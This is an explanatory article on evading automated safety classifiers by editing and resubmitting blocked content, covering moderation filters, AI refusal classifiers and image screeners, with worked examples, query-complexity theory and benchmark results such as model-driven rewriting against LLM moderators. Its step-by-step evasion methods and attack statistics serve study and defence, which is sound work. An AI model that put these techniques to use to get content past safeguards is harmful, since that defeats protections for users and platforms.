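# Minimal-edit resubmission as an attack on automated safety classifiers

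## Filters, verdicts and edited resubmission

Online services use automated safety classifiers to screen much of what people send them. These are programs, today usually machine-learning models, that sort content into categories such as acceptable and prohibited. Social networks, games and comment sections use moderation classifiers to decide whether users' content breaks a platform's rules. Companies that offer AI models use refusal classifiers to decide whether an AI system should decline a request or withhold an answer. When a classifier blocks a message, the sender can change it slightly and resubmit it, and sometimes the new version passes even though it means the same thing. Deliberately repeating this until a version passes is an attack on the classifier, and it requires no knowledge of how the classifier works.

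Platforms have long used spam filters and lists of banned words, but their heavy reliance on AI is more recent. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2026) recounts that in 2017 Facebook called its use of AI against violent extremist content "fairly recent". A year later Mark Zuckerberg told US senators that AI had flagged, before any person saw it, 99 percent of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content the company removed. Platforms handed more of the work to software when the pandemic cut the number of human moderators and social media use surged, and they have not taken it back. This matters for resubmission because software that keeps no record of earlier submissions cannot notice when it gets the same post a third time with one word changed, as a human moderator probably would.

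In this attack, a submitter (a person, script or AI agent) sends content to a filter, which returns a verdict, usually allow or block. If the filter blocks the content, the submitter makes a minimal edit, a change small enough that the content still means the same thing to human readers, and resubmits it. This repeats until a version passes or the submitter gives up.

For example, a forum for concertgoers might ban ticket resale. A member writes "Selling two tickets for Saturday, 90 each, message me", and the filter blocks it. The member then tries "Two spare seats for Saturday, 90 each, message me", and the post appears. Readers understand it as the same offer.

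### From score to verdict

Most classifiers produce a number, and somebody has to decide how to turn it into a verdict. OpenAI, for instance, offers developers a free moderation service that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, such as harassment or violence. A higher score means the model is more confident that the content belongs in the category. The service also returns a true-or-false flag, but OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as "signals for your application's policy, not as an automatic blocking decision".

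Filters usually turn a score into a verdict by blocking anything that scores above a threshold. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a guide to using the service with NVIDIA's guardrail software, includes sample code that refuses anything OpenAI flags, then checks the violence score against a threshold of 0.5. That value is arbitrary. OpenAI warns that developers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate because it keeps upgrading the underlying model.

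The filter blocks a message *x* when its score *s(x)* is above the threshold *t*. A submitter whose message is blocked looks for a version *x′* that means the same to a reader but has *s(x′) ≤ t*. The attack exploits the difference between the forum's rule, which is about what a post means, and the filter's verdict, which depends only on the score.

A false positive is acceptable content that a filter blocks, and a false negative is prohibited content that it allows. Lowering the filter's threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. In an invented example, members of the ticket forum write 10,000 posts a day, of which 200 offer tickets for resale. With the threshold at 0.8, the filter blocks 170 of the offers and misses 30. It also blocks 98 of the 9,800 acceptable posts. The false positive rate (the share of acceptable content that the filter blocks) is only 1 percent,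 but more than a third of the 268 blocked posts broke no rule. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 might catch 20 more offers but raise the false positive rate to 4 percent. The filter would then block 392 acceptable posts a day along with 190 offers.

Real filters can do much better than that on the content they pick out. Before Twitter tested a prompt for people about to post offensive replies, it had annotators judge a sample of the replies its classifier would have selected. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports that a majority of annotators called 95 percent of the 1,929 labelled replies toxic and 5 percent not. The 5 percent is a share of the selected replies, so it differs from the false positive rate, which is the share of all acceptable replies that the classifier selects and can't be calculated from this sample. Even so, on a platform of Twitter's size, 5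 percent would give many people a fair complaint.

A successful evasive resubmission is also a false negative, but one that the submitter deliberately searched for. A filter's miss rate on ordinary posts is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work against someone who keeps trying.

### What the submitter sees

Platforms often give a quick and rather specific verdict. Roblox, a gaming platform with a large underage audience, replaces the offending part of a chat message with number signs before the message appears, which reveals the words the filter caught. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and their co-authors (2026) collected about 2 million chat lines from four Roblox games and found masking in 88,273 of them, about 4 percent.

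Other platforms step in while the user is still writing. Twitter's prompt showed people their draft reply and let them edit it, delete it or send it unchanged. OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for news sites, built a similar feature and gives users one chance per comment to reconsider. Simon, in *OpenWeb tests the impact of "nudges" in online discussions*, explains this limit as a way to keep users from gaming the system. Many platforms instead remove content after it is posted, so the author may not learn the verdict until others have read the post.

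After an evasive edit to a forum post, other members must still understand the offer, because the poster wants an audience. Someone who submits a request to an AI model wants an answer, so the model must still understand the edited request and respond with something useful.

The feedback also differs. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier declines a developer's request, the developer gets a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation. The response contains no score and does not identify the words that triggered the refusal. In Anthropic's apps, when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, the app by default reruns it on a less capable model and shows a notice, as *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains. Users who switch this off can edit the message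 and retry. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block, and rewording the message will not help much in that case.

Not every refusal comes from a classifier. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes classifier refusals from input validation errors and from cases where the model itself declines in ordinary prose.

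A provider can also hide the filter's verdict, so that the submitter cannot easily tell a block from a mediocre answer. This makes the cycle of editing and resubmitting harder to run, but honest users cannot easily tell the difference either. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic changed course after a backlash against safeguards that had silently downgraded some requests to Fable 5.

### What edited resubmission is not

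Some people disguise content from the start. A forum member who has heard that the filter blocks the word "tickets" may write "t1ckets" in their first post, and whole communities adopt such substitutes, known as algospeak. They are acting on rumour or habit, not on a verdict from the filter. A system that looks for near copies of blocked posts will miss these posts because it has no blocked original to compare them with.

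In an appeal, the author leaves the content as it is and asks somebody to change the verdict. In the European Union, users can take a platform's decision to an outside body. Courthouse News reports that one of these, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026. AI companies have rough equivalents. OpenAI asks people to contact support if it keeps blocking their clearly benign requests, and Anthropic lets security researchers apply for verified access. All of these routes involve forms and waiting, while an edit takes seconds, so even people with a good case may edit first.

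A user can also split a forbidden task into innocent parts. The ticket seller could post "I have two spare seats for Saturday", then "90 each", then "message me". No single post is an edited copy of the blocked one, and a filter that checks one post at a time has little basis for blocking any of them. To catch this, a defender has to read the parts together, which is a different problem from recognising a second version of the same message. In real use, people mix these practices. Kaushik and Hasan observed several habits in Roblox players whose messages the filter had masked before, including respelling words and spreading a message over several lines.

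### Honest and evasive edits

Many people who edit and resend are doing what the service asked them to do. In August 2025, in a forum thread titled *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, a developer posted an OpenAI error message with the instruction to "try again with a different prompt". Anthropic notes that editing the previous message before retrying on Fable 5 often helps. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* suggests that users with an allowed request retry with a narrower scope and less unnecessary detail. It adds that changing the wording does not change whether a request is allowed. That is true of the policy, but the wording can change the classifier's score, which is why rewording can help.

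The advice exists because classifiers produce false positives. Anthropic acknowledges that benign security work, life-science research and machine-learning work can set off its classifiers. After Anthropic released its Opus 4.7 model, SC Media reported more than 30 complaints in April 2026 alone about blocks on seemingly harmless content in Claude Code, the company's coding tool.

The ticket forum shows the cases a defence has to tell apart. The scores are invented, and the threshold is 0.8.

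| Blocked version | Next version | What the author did |
|---|---|---|
| "Selling two tickets for Saturday, 90 each, message me" (0.93) | "Two spare seats for Saturday, 90 each, message me" (0.71) | Kept the forbidden offer and changed the words: evasive |
| "Selling two tickets for Saturday, 90 each, message me" (0.93) | "Can't make Saturday after all. Does the venue give refunds?" (0.12) | Dropped the offer: honest |
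| "Warning: a man at the gate is selling fake tickets" (0.84) | "Warning: a man at the gate is cheating people with forged passes" (0.35) | Reworded a post that never broke the rule: honest |

The member who asks about refunds has changed the meaning, so strictly speaking this is not a minimal edit, and software that compares meanings could detect that. The fraud warning is harder to handle because its author, like the ticket seller, changed a few words and kept the meaning. The two cases differ in whether the original post broke the rule. The filter got that wrong the first time, and no measure of similarity between versions can show whether it did.

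The best evidence on how common each kind of edit is comes from Twitter's prompt, which the company tested on about 219,000 users for six weeks in 2021. People sent 69 percent of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9 percent and revised 22 percent. Katsaros and colleagues coded 100 of the revised replies by hand. In 37, the user had removed profanity or an attack. In 18, the user had obscured a profane word, for instance with asterisks, and in 9 had abbreviated it. In another 9, the user had replaced one attack with another. A further 23 showed no real change, and 3 were more offensive than before.

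We can't read the 18 as a rate of evasion, because Twitter blocked nothing in this test and anyone could send the original with one click. Some of those people may have added asterisks to be slightly more polite. Unlike the prompt, a filter that blocks text gives people a reason to disguise it, so the evasive share could well be higher there. The sample is also small and covers only offensive replies in English.

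OpenWeb's figures look similar, but its success rates depend on the filter's own output. In its 2020 test, 34 percent of users edited their comment after the nudge, 36 percent posted it anyway, 12 percent left and 18 percent reposted it, either after refreshing the page or as a reply elsewhere. Simon counts 54 percent of the edits as successes because the new version went straight to publication or to a human moderator, where the system would otherwise have rejected it. Lang, in *Quality on the Open Web is on the Rise Thanks to "Nudges"*, gives 58 percent for January 2021, when 1.9 million comments triggered a nudge. A user who reconsiders and one who puts spaces between the letters of an insult both count as successes if the score falls far enough, and Simon's examples include edits of the second kind. They also include people who changed the wrong part of the comment, apparently because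 they could not tell which part had triggered the nudge. Such a person may try several times and, judged only by the number of attempts, look much like an attacker.

Treating every edited retry as an attack will therefore punish some people the filter has already wrongly flagged, while ignoring retries leaves the ticket seller free to continue. A stateless classifier judges each submission separately, so it treats the seller's fifth version the same as a stranger's first. A stateful classifier also takes earlier submissions into account. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, for example, describes filters that the company can make more sensitive for users who repeatedly violate its policies.

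## Why a small edit can change a verdict

A stateless filter scores every version of a message from scratch, so a submitter needs only one version that stays under the threshold. Researchers working on spam filters wrote this search down as a mathematical problem in the 2000s. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, give a common form of it: of all the messages the filter would allow, find the one that differs least from the original. The submitter also needs readers to understand the result. With that condition added, and with *x*, *s* and *t* as before, the problem is to

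minimise *d(x, x′)*, subject to *s(x′) ≤ t* and *u(x, x′) ≥ ½*.

The distance *d(x, x′)* measures how much of the text the submitter changed, for instance by counting altered words. The condition *s(x′) ≤ t* means that the new version passes. The term *u(x, x′)* is the share of readers who understand the original meaning from the new version. The requirement that this share be at least half is a choice, and a ticket seller who needs only one buyer could accept a smaller share.

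Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, measure how far an edited spam email is from the version that makes the best sales pitch for the spammer's product. Every change adds to the distance, and removing the product's name adds more than removing most other words because it weakens the pitch more.

In practice, an attacker only needs a version that passes and that buyers understand, which is much easier to find than the exact minimum in the formula. Lowd and Meek proved that, for simple filters that add up weights for the words in a message, someone who sees only the verdicts can find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of attempts this takes grows only moderately with the size of the filter's vocabulary.

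### Distance in characters and distance in meaning

Software can easily count the characters an edit changes, but that count is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Changing "Selling two tickets" to "Seeking two tickets" replaces two letters and turns a forbidden offer into a request. Rewriting the original post as "Two spare seats for Saturday" changes far more letters, but the post is still an offer.

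Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) make the same point with a line of Shakespeare in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" replaces four letters and reverses the compliment, while a badly garbled version of the whole line remains readable. They list four constraints an edit may have to satisfy. It should keep the meaning, stay grammatical, stay close to the original in characters and not look suspicious. Which of these matter depends on the audience. People who download a pirated PDF don't care that someone has visibly altered it, and ticket buyers will probably forgive odd spelling too, but visible edits matter more when a member might report the post.

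Morris and colleagues also checked whether the edits made by two leading programs from earlier research had kept the meaning of the text. The programs swapped words for synonyms until a classifier of film reviews gave the wrong answer. People rated whether the edits preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree", and the averages were 3.28 and 2.70. One edit had changed "riveting" to "baffling". When the researchers tightened one program's rules so that its edits better kept the meaning and grammar, its success rate fell from over 80 percent to under 20 percent. Those classifiers are old, so the lower figure is weak evidence about current filters. But the drop is a good reason to distrust any success rate for edited text whose meaning nobody has checked.

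### A linear filter, step by step

The simplest filter that shows the effect gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights. Suppose the ticket forum uses one with invented weights of 1.2 for "selling", 1.5 for "tickets", 0.6 for "cheap" and 0 for every other word. It also adds a constant of −2.0, called the bias, so that a post containing none of these words gets a low score. It then converts the sum *z* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z) and blocks the post if the probability is above 0.5.

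For "Selling tickets, cheap", the sum is 1.2 + 1.5 + 0.6 − 2.0 = 1.3. That gives a probability of 0.79, and the filter blocks the post. The seller can try changing one word at a time.

| Version | Sum | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | 1.3 | 0.79 | Block |
| "cheap" left out | 0.7 | 0.67 | Block |
| "selling" misspelled | 0.1 | 0.52 | Block |
| "tickets" misspelled | −0.2 | 0.45 | Allow |

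A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a sum of zero, so the seller has to take at least 1.3 off the sum. Only "tickets" has a weight that large. If the seller misspells it, the misspelled word is not on the filter's list and adds nothing to the sum, but concertgoers can still read it.

One remedy is to spread the weight more evenly. If all three words weighed 1.1, the original post would still score 1.3, but misspelling any one of them would leave a sum of 0.2 and a probability of 0.55, so the seller would have to alter two words. Zhang and colleagues describe a measure of this, called weight evenness, which runs from 0 to 1. The first set of weights scores 0.73 and the even set scores 1. They also warn that trimming a filter's word list can make the filter easier to evade, even when its accuracy on ordinary mail stays the same, because the submitter has fewer words to change.

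Even weights can also block harmless posts, though. If a member posts "Selling my guitar, cheap", the sum is −0.2 under the original weights and the post appears. Under the even weights it is 0.2 and the filter blocks it. Neither "guitar" nor a misspelled "tickets" has a weight, so the filter can't block the ticket post and allow the guitar post. To do that, it would need to recognise which unfamiliar words are altered spellings of familiar ones. Many platforms attempt this by normalising text (undoing common respellings) before they score it.

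### Models that read context

Many current filters use language models, in which the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so there is no fixed weight for "tickets" that a typo could delete. In "Selling two tikcets for Saturday, 90 each", the rest of the sentence makes it fairly clear what the seller is offering.

A typo can still impair these models because they process text as tokens, the pieces that a program called a tokenizer cuts it into. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, shows that one widely used tokenizer keeps "doctor" whole but cuts the misspelling "doctro" into "doc" and "tro". The model then receives an unfamiliar pair of tokens instead of a familiar one. Tokenizers that use smaller pieces throughout cut the correct and misspelled words more consistently, and typos tend to impair models built on them less.

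The effect of a typo also depends on which word it changes. *Adv-BERT* (2020) tested this on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, by having it judge whether film reviews were positive. BERT got 92.9 percent right on clean text. One typo in a random word of each review lowered accuracy to 86.1 percent. A typo in the least informative word lowered it only to 91.7 percent, while one in the most informative word lowered it to 69.0 percent. So although BERT uses context, its verdict often depended on a single word, much as the linear filter's depends on "tickets".

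Newer and larger models cope with damaged spelling much better. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave models school mathematics problems split into single characters, so no word reached the model as a familiar token. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a large open model, fell only from 95.6 to 93.0 percent, while that of the smallest model in the same family fell from 58.9 to 24.0 percent. Spotting a forbidden offer is a different task, but it also requires the model to work out what the words are.

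A model that handles misspellings correctly may still change its verdict when a text is rephrased. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tests guard models (language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe) on paraphrases of the same text and measures how much their scores vary. It also counts how often at least one paraphrase flips the label. This count is the relevant measure for edited resubmission, because the submitter needs only one version to pass.

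The weakness may lie in a very small part of a model. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) reports that deliberately chosen edits can reduce leading toxicity classifiers to near-zero accuracy. Furniturewala and Zubiaga examined several classifiers' attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Switching off a single head restored up to 70.4 percentage points of the accuracy lost to the edits in one classifier, and up to 37.3 points in Llama Guard 2, an open guard model from Meta. Accuracy on unedited text fell by at most 0.6 points.

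This resembles the linear filter with one heavily weighted word, except that nobody can find the weak point by reading a list of weights. The weakness is sometimes more spread out. On one of their two datasets, Furniturewala and Zubiaga found that adding training examples worked better than switching off a head, which they attribute to the classifier's computation being distributed over more components. They also found that edits did more damage on text about some minority groups than on text about others, so the same filter protects some groups less well.

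### From spam filters to toxicity scores

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to mislead a model. Many date the study of adversarial examples to 2014, when a paper showed that imperceptible changes to images could fool deep neural networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving it readable.

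Spammers had been doing this by hand. They misspelled words that filters associated with spam, which removed positive weights from the sum above, and added words typical of legitimate mail, which brought in negative ones. In 2005 they began putting the whole message into an attached image, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with software that extracted the text from images, and spammers then added random noise to the images.

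The first tests of a toxicity scorer came in 2017, just after Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that rates how toxic a comment is, with a public website where anyone could score a sentence. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) made small changes to the spelling or punctuation of the insulting words in nine of the website's sample phrases. The phrases' scores fell from between 79 and 91 percent to between 2 and 20 percent. They also found that most misspelled or random words got the same score of 34 percent, which suggests that Perspective treated unfamiliar words more or less alike.

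They also tried the opposite, changing the meaning but keeping the insulting words. Adding "not" to the sample phrases turned the insults into denials, yet the scores stayed between 65 and 84 percent. The forum's linear filter would make the same mistake with "Not selling tickets, cheap or otherwise", because it gives "not" no weight.

The 2017 test used nine hand-picked phrases, so it shows that a weakness exists but not how common it is. Perspective was also new and openly experimental at the time. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), which focuses on negation, reports that the service had not improved significantly since that test. Google is now retiring Perspective, and the API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day.

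### Simple changes to images

The noise that spammers once used still works to some extent on far more capable systems. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial image-screening services, from OpenAI, Amazon and Google, with about 600,000 queries. The tests used seven simple photo-editing transformations, including blurring, noise and colour changes. None required knowledge of the service or fine-tuning against it.

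The researchers first submitted each original image and kept only those that the service flagged. They then altered the flagged images and counted how many passed. This let them measure how easily a small change undoes a correct verdict, separately from how often the service misses ordinary prohibited images.

Each of the three services flagged more than 90 percent of the same 1,000 pornographic images. Three of the transformations changed only the colours, and the share of flagged images that then passed ranged from under 1 percent to 44 percent, depending on the service and the transformation. The other four could be applied at different strengths. The study limited these with a software measure of structural similarity, on which 1 means two images are identical, to avoid ruining the pictures. With the limit at 0.6, one kind of noise got 30 percent of flagged images past OpenAI's service,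 32 percent past Google's and 46 percent past Amazon's.

Alecci and colleagues then tested OpenAI's service on other kinds of content. The table gives the range for the three colour changes.

| Images | Flagged at first | Passed after a colour change |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 912 of 1,000 | 1 to 8 percent |
| Sexual, violent and self-harm categories of a safety benchmark | 704 of 3,010 | 16 to 35 percent |
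| Memes from a hate-speech benchmark | 1,337 of 11,605 | 14 to 21 percent |

Averaged over all the transformations, self-harm images passed most often within the safety benchmark, followed by sexual images. At most of the similarity limits, violent images passed least often. The meme results are harder to interpret because OpenAI's documentation says that its hate category covers only text, so the service may have flagged many of the memes for something else, such as violence.

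The study does not establish why the rates differ so much. The pornographic images may have been explicit enough to score far above the threshold, while many of the benchmark images may have been borderline. In the linear example, a post with a sum of 0.1 is much easier to edit below the threshold than one with a sum of 1.3. The rates also depend on what the researchers counted as a block. Amazon's service, for instance, returns labels but no overall verdict, and they counted any label as a block.

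Each of these figures is for a single transformation, so a submitter who tries several would succeed more often. When edited images did not have to stay similar to the originals, between 86 and 100 percent of the pornographic images that OpenAI's service had flagged passed at some strength of blur or noise. But a strong enough blur hides any picture from people as well as from software. Even the figures with a similarity limit are based on a software measure of similarity rather than on viewers' reports of what they could make out.

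### How much disguise readers tolerate

People cope easily with small spelling errors and often don't notice them, as *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty* (2019) observes. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) replaced letters in common English words with similar-looking symbols to find out when words stop being legible. They showed crowd workers two altered versions of the same word, without the original, asked which was easier to read, if either, and collected some 30,000 judgments. Counting the replaced letters was not enough to predict legibility. A simple statistical model that used this count and how far each replacement was from the original agreed with the researchers' own judgments of legibility only 56.7 percent of the time. The workers saw each word without a surrounding sentence, so words in a real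 post should be easier to make out.

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) formally defines this limit. In its notation, *d* is the level of disguise, *U(d)* is the share of an audience that recovers the original meaning, and *D(d)* is the chance that a detector flags the message. Both *U(d)* and *D(d)* fall as the disguise gets heavier. For a single message, the critical point is the lowest *d* at which fewer than half of the audience understands it. The paper calls the average of this point over many messages the Majority Understandable Modulation (MUM). The MUM depends on the audience, because people who share slang and background can follow heavier disguise.

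The submitter wants a message that passes the filter and is still understood, so the best level of disguise *d* is the one that maximises *U(d)* × (1 − *D(d)*), where *U(d)* is the share of readers who understand the message and *D(d)* is the chance that the filter catches it. Suppose that with light disguise, 90 percent of forum members understand an offer and the filter has a 70 percent chance of catching it. This gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Moderate disguise, with 60 percent understanding and a 30 percent chance of detection, gives 0.42. Heavy disguise, with 20 percent understanding and a 10 percent chance of detection, gives 0.18. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a submitter who wants to reach an audience stops well short of the most evasive version.

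To measure the curves, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and disguised between one and five words in each, using seven strategies such as respelling, abbreviation and code words, which produced 700 variants. Seven language models then judged whether each statement was misinformation. The models also stood in for readers by trying to reconstruct the disguised words, and a reconstruction counted only if it matched the original by at least 95 percent.

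Respelling mostly failed to evade the detectors. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, still flagged more than 80 percent of the statements with five words respelled. Furniturewala and Zubiaga report near-zero accuracy, but they tested edits chosen to defeat particular classifiers. The respellings here followed familiar conventions that probably appear often in a language model's training data.

Code words were more effective at evading the detectors but harder for readers to understand. GPT-4o-mini missed half of the statements once they contained an average of about 2.7 code words, according to the main results (an appendix gives 3.7). But it failed to reconstruct half of the code words even when statements averaged fewer than one. All seven models lost the meaning before they stopped flagging the statement. If human readers did the same, code words would be nearly useless for reaching a broad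 audience.

Results from language models probably don't show how well people understand altered messages. Exact reconstruction is a harsh test of understanding, because a forum member who reads "two spare seats" can grasp the offer without guessing that the seller first wrote "tickets". Language models also don't share a community's habits. In *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators, who used algospeak to evade moderation they considered unjustified while still reaching their target audiences. Fillies and colleagues acknowledge that their results still need experiments with people, so the definition of the MUM is more useful at present than any value they give for it.

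When someone sends a disguised request to an AI system, the model that answers has to understand it. Filters run on every message, so companies have reason to keep them smaller than the models they protect. The results of Zhuo and colleagues suggest that a large model may understand damaged text that a small one misreads. But disguise can also make the answers worse. When Zhuo and colleagues padded mathematics problems with meaningless characters, the accuracy of one mid-sized model fell from 95.6 to 57.5 percent, and to 2.2 percent with heavier padding. A submitter who disguises a request that heavily may get it past the filter and receive a useless answer.

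## How repeated attempts raise the chance of success

A filter that blocks most edited versions of a message can still fail against someone who keeps resubmitting, because each attempt is another chance to get through.

Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of passing, and no attempt affects another. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

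1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a filter stops 98 percent of attempts, *p* is 0.02. A submitter has an 18 percent chance of getting a version through in 10 attempts and an 87 percent chance in 100. The chance passes 50 percent at the 35th attempt. If the platform improves the filter to stop 99 percent of attempts, the submitter needs 69 attempts to reach the same chance. The extra attempts could discourage someone who edits by hand but hardly matter to someone running a script.

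### When some items never pass

The formula treats all prohibited items as equally hard to get through, which is rarely true. Suppose half of the blocked posts on the ticket forum contain a link to a resale site. The filter detects the link however the seller words the rest, and the offer is useless without it, so these posts never pass. Each edited version of the other posts has a 4 percent chance of passing. The average chance per attempt is still 2 percent, but with repeated attempts, fewer posts get through than the formula predicts.

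| Attempts per post | Passed, if every post has a 2 percent chance | Passed, if half have 4 percent and half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% |

The last column levels off at the share of posts that have any chance of passing. When posts differ in their chance of passing, putting the average chance into the formula overstates how many will eventually pass, because easy posts raise the average but can each add only one success to the count.

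The two forums in the table look almost the same after ten attempts per post, so a short test reveals little. Even a curve that has levelled off does not prove that the remaining items are safe. If the posts with links had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing on each attempt, instead of zero, about 1 percent of them would pass within 100 attempts and 63 percent within 10,000.

Attempts on the same item are also rarely independent. A filter that recognises one misspelling of "tickets" will probably recognise a similar one, so a series of near-identical edits raises the chance of success by less than the formula suggests. But a submitter who learns from each failure can raise it by much more.

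### What a verdict adds to blind retrying

A padlock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, so opening it by guessing and pulling on the shackle takes about 5,000 tries on average. If each dial clicks at the right digit, 40 tries are always enough. A filter's score, like the click, shows partial progress. In the linear filter described earlier, leaving out "cheap" lowered the sum from 1.3 to 0.7. The filter still blocked the post, but a seller who could see the score would know that the edit had helped and would keep it while trying another. A seller who saw only "blocked" couldn't tell whether the edit had helped.

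Once a version has passed, however, plain verdicts are enough to show which edits matter. Suppose the seller misspells all three weighted words in "Selling tickets, cheap". The sum falls to −2.0 and the post passes, but it looks terrible, so the seller restores the words one at a time. Restoring "cheap" raises the sum to −1.4, and restoring "selling" as well raises it to −0.2, so both versions pass. Restoring "tickets" brings the sum back to 1.3, and the filter blocks the post. After these three submissions, the seller knows that only the misspelling of "tickets" was necessary.

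The order in which the seller restores the words matters, though. If the seller restores "tickets" first, the post still passes, with a sum of −0.5. But restoring either of the other two words would then take the sum above zero, so the seller has to keep two misspellings when one would be enough. Lowd and Meek's method for filters of this kind therefore includes a second check, which tries to replace any two edits with a single different one. Here it would replace the misspellings of "selling" and "cheap" with a misspelling of "tickets", and the post would still pass.

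These two checks guarantee Lowd and Meek's result that the final version has at most twice the minimum number of edits. When the seller can make no further improvement, undoing any one edit would take the sum above the threshold, and no new edit lowers the sum as much as any two existing edits together. Suppose the best possible version needs *k* edits and the seller's has more than 2*k*. The *k* edits then lower the sum by less than 2*k* of the seller's edits do. But 2*k* of the seller's edits are too few to pass, because the seller cannot drop even one. The *k* edits would therefore also fail, which contradicts the assumption that they pass.

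### How many queries a simple filter withstands

In 2004, Dalvi and others tried to anticipate spammers by calculating their best strategy, assuming the spammers knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek thought this assumption unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could learn by sending test messages, or queries. They call a filter learnable, and therefore vulnerable, if the number of queries needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features, such as the words the filter checks for. Otherwise, the number usually grows exponentially. If a submitter can either alter or leave alone each of 30 words, trying every combination would take over a billion queries, whereas an attack that needed the cube of the number of words would take 27,000.

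How much repeated attempts help depends on the filter's structure. If a filter blocks a message only when several particular features occur together, the submitter can learn the whole rule with one query per feature, by starting from a blocked message, changing one feature at a time and seeing which changes let it through. At the other extreme, if a filter allows only two messages, someone who has the worse one can find the better one only by luck or by trying an exponential number of alternatives.

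Linear filters are relatively easy to attack. If the features vary continuously, the attacker can get as close as they like to the least disruptive evasion by repeatedly halving the range in which the verdict changes. The best plan is then to alter the single feature that lowers the score most for the disruption it causes. Filters that only record whether a word is present are harder to analyse. Lowd and Meek proved that determining whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Yet their guarantee holds for these filters as long as every change is equally disruptive, so an attacker can find a good evasion without understanding much of the filter.

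*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends this beyond linear filters to classifiers for which either the blocked or the allowed items form a convex set, meaning that everything on a straight line between two members is also in the set. Mapping the boundary of such a set can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. An attacker who only wants to evade the classifier with close to the smallest possible change doesn't necessarily need that many queries, because they can ignore most of the boundary.

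These results rest on assumptions that favour the attacker, who knows which features the filter uses, can submit any combination of them, and starts with one blocked and one allowed message. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that unrestricted queries and a known penalty for every change are an idealisation. The filter must also give consistent verdicts and stay the same throughout, and nobody may react to the stream of queries, which rules out a filter that remembers earlier submissions.

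A polynomial number of submissions can still be large. Suppose a filter's vocabulary has 10,000 words and the submitter's current version contains ten edits. That makes 45 pairs of edits, each with almost 10,000 possible replacements, so checking them all would take about 450,000 submissions. A spammer with a private copy of the filter could do that overnight. A forum member could not, but forum members rarely need a near-minimal edit.

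### Twelve rounds against thirteen moderators

The theory does not cover large language models, which are neither linear nor convex. The most detailed evidence on repeated editing for these models comes from a test in which a language model also did the editing. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected 5,002 texts from Chinese e-commerce, social media and local-service platforms that had escaped moderation but that users later reported. The texts fall into five categories: pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that diverts users elsewhere. Moderation experts recorded what each text meant and how its author had disguised it.

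The researchers sorted the texts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25, grouping those with similar meanings and similar kinds of disguise. They then looked for a rewriting strategy that worked across a whole cluster. In each of twelve rounds, one model rewrote every text in the cluster, and the moderator under test gave a verdict on each rewrite with a short reason. A comparison model scored whether the harmful meaning was still recognisable. Another model read these results and proposed a new strategy, which replaced the old one only if it scored better on the whole cluster.

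The thirteen moderators were language models instructed to act as moderation classifiers. Seven were leading models. The other six were three small open models, each in its original form and after extra training on moderation data. A rewrite counted as a success only if it passed the moderator and kept a recognisable harmful meaning. On average, 80.3 percent of rewrites succeeded against the leading models and 91.2 percent against the small ones.

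Those figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, because the texts had already escaped one filter. To provide one, Jian and colleagues also submitted the original texts to the seven leading models with the same instructions.

| Moderator | Original texts missed | Successful rewrites after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
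| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
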